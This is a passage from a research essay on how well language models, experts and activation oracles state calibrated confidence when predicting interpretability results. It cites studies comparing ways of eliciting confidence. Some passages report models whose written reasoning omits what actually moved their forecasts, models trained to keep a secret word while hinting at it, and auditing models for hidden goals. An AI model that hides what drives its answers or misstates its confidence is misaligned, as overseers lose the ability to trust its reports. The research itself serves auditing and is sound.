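The models were right on 14% to 26% of the questions and the experts on about 20%. On multiple-choice questions the experts scored 27%, about what guessing would give. But the experts' accuracy rose with their feasibility ratings, from about 5% when they thought a prediction was impossible without the experiment to about 80% when they thought it was very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever feasibility or confidence they stated. One of them, Qwen 3 235B, had an average confidence of 4.7 out of 5 and an accuracy of 17%.

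However, the models' ratings were somewhat informative, since some models gave lower ratings on numerical questions, which were harder. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average confidence of 3.8 on multiple-choice questions, where it was right 34% of the time, and 2.2 on numerical questions, where it was right 14% of the time. GPT-5.2 showed a similar difference.

Sehwag and colleagues describe the experts as strongly calibrated, but a rating of 5 isn't a probability, so comparing it with a hit rate of 80% can't measure calibration. The ratings do show resolution, meaning that hit rates differ between ratings. Replacing each rating with its past hit rate would turn the ratings into calibrated probabilities.

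The gain from doing this has a limit. If the experts were right at least 5% of the time at every rating and 20% of the time overall, at most a fifth of their answers can have had the top rating. Suppose exactly a fifth did, and the rest were right 5% of the time. Stating 80% for the top-rated answers and 5% for the rest would then give a Brier score of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for stating 20% every time. The real improvement would be smaller, because some answers fell between these extremes.

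The experts may also have had an advantage. The researchers switched off web search for the models, but one expert's published answer cites particular figures in earlier papers. This expert called a ratio measured in collisions of gold nuclei very feasible to predict because an earlier run of the same experiment had given about 0.4. The expert's answer of 0.4 was at the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect finding a similar published result, as an interpretability researcher might do for a familiar kind of attention head. An expert's sense of what is predictable could be much less reliable for a new mechanism.

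Models were also more accurate on the questions that experts rated as feasible. A researcher could therefore judge a question's feasibility herself to decide how much weight to give a model's prediction. The newest models in this study were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their developers have since released stronger models, so these model results are probably out of date.

### Five ways to get a confidence from an activation oracle

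An activation oracle answers questions about what is going on inside a network. It is a language model that researchers have trained to take another model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary language. They insert the activations by adding them to the oracle's own. If h is a list of activations from the model under study and r is the oracle's list at the position where it goes in, the oracle continues with

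r + s · |r| · h/|h|

where |r| and |h| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors, and s is normally 1. The other model therefore supplies a direction, scaled to the size of activation that the oracle expects.

The oracle's answer doesn't indicate how reliable it is. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence in the answer. To get answers they could check, they used copies of a model, each trained to give hints about one of 20 secret words without saying it. The oracle had to name the word from the activations alone. Using 20 words, 100 prompts and three versions of the question, they collected 6,000 answers for each method on each of four oracles.

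The first method uses the probability that the oracle assigned to its answer while writing it. The second runs the same question twenty times with some randomness and uses the share of replies that give the most common answer. In the third, the oracle gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The fourth prompts the oracle for a label from "very low" to "very high" and, in the version shown here, uses the probability it assigns to "very high". The fifth, forced choice, calculates the oracle's probability of answering with each of the 20 words and rescales these probabilities to add up to 100%.

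The table shows the range across the four oracles. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and hit rate across ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The AUC again measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error (low is good) | AUC (high is good) |
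|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The written confidence numbers were uninformative. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time. The label method elicits the same judgement but works better, because the probability of "very high" varies between answers even though it is nearly always the most likely label.

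With the smallest oracle, the probability of the answer and the agreement method separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.83. But the probability of the answer was badly calibrated, so its Brier score was worse, at 0.25 against 0.16. A statistical correction can fix poor calibration if some correct answers are known. Five known secret words were also enough to choose a good amount of randomness for the agreement method.

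Forced choice did best because most wrong answers in free text didn't name any of the 20 words. The oracle wrote something like "secret" or "password" instead. When it had to choose from the list, it often picked the right word on the same samples, so it had more information from the activations than its first answer showed.

The method works only if the right answer is on the list. It has no "none of these" option, so the probabilities of the 20 listed words would add up to 100% even if the hidden word weren't among them. Someone auditing a model for a hidden goal has no such list. Torrielli and colleagues recommend the agreement method for that case, if there are also no known answers to use for tuning. A guess at a hidden word is also much easier to check than an explanation of how a network computes something, so these results don't show that an oracle's confidence in a mechanism would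 be calibrated.

### Stated and internal confidence

The oracles' written numbers failed even though other methods could extract useful confidences from the same models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem in a small language model trained to forecast news events. A probe trained on the model's activations to predict whether its answer would be correct had a calibration error of 0.044 on about 3,000 test forecasts, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Answers that the model put at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. On two general-purpose models, using the probe instead of the stated probabilities reduced the error from 0.287 to 0.054 and from 0.255 to 0.102.

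Part of this advantage comes from the probe's training on thousands of settled questions, whereas the stated probabilities were not corrected using those outcomes. For the news forecaster, both methods had an AUC of 0.76, so the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and correcting the stated probabilities might have closed the gap. On mathematics problems, with a model trained to state calibrated confidences, its stated confidences, once corrected, had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

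The larger of the two general-purpose models provides better evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated probability. The probe's AUC was 0.78, against 0.69 for the stated probability. The probe kept a clear advantage after the researchers removed cases where it could have picked up a probability the model had already written in its reasoning.

The written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the news forecaster's prompt. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs. A researcher who asks a model to forecast the result of an ablation therefore can't rely on the model's explanation to judge the forecast. She needs a record of how its earlier forecasts turned out, preferably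 on similar experiments. The probe's calibration error rose to 0.140 on questions from a news source outside the training data.

### A baseline for human researchers

When nobody knows the overall hit rate, a researcher could compare her Brier score with a model's. The model's score would also be harder to beat than the score from giving every experiment the same probability, because the model takes the details of each experiment into account. She would write down her own probability first, so that the model's number can't influence it. A colleague would then give the model the same description of the experiment, without her forecast.

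Suppose the true chance of a pass is 80% in each of a series of experiments, and the researcher's forecast is 80% while the model's is 60%. Her expected Brier score is better by 0.04. By the formula used earlier for rounding, her average lead takes about 64 independent experiments to reach two standard errors. If the model's forecast were 70%, it would take about 256. A few dozen comparisons could therefore show that one forecaster is much better, but not which of two similarly accurate forecasters is better.

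If the model's forecasts are more accurate than the researcher's, hers may still be worth having. The squared error of an average of two forecasts is never larger than the average of their squared errors. For example, if her forecast is 80%, the model's is 40% and the test passes, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The average forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16. She may also know things that aren't in the description, such as that a similar head in another model had a backup.

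The forecasting model must not have had access to the result. GPT-2 small would be a poor choice of network for such a test, because current models' training data probably includes descriptions of its Name Mover Heads. New experiments on a recent network avoid this problem and take little compute. Before ablating several hundred heads, a team could ask the model for the probability that each ablation will lower a logit difference by at least 20%. The team could then use half the results to correct the model's calibration and the other half to test the corrected forecasts. It would have to do this for each kind of experiment, because none of the studies above asked models to forecast ablations or patches, and the accuracy of even the best model in Bansal and colleagues' study varied widely between tasks.

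This baseline is easiest to set up for forecasts of results. A model can also divide 100% among rival mechanisms and a catch-all, but scoring its probabilities, like scoring a person's, requires a rule for deciding which answer is right. Using a network with a planted mechanism would provide such a rule. Another option is to score written hypotheses by the results they imply, as Xie and colleagues did for mechanisms in the natural sciences.
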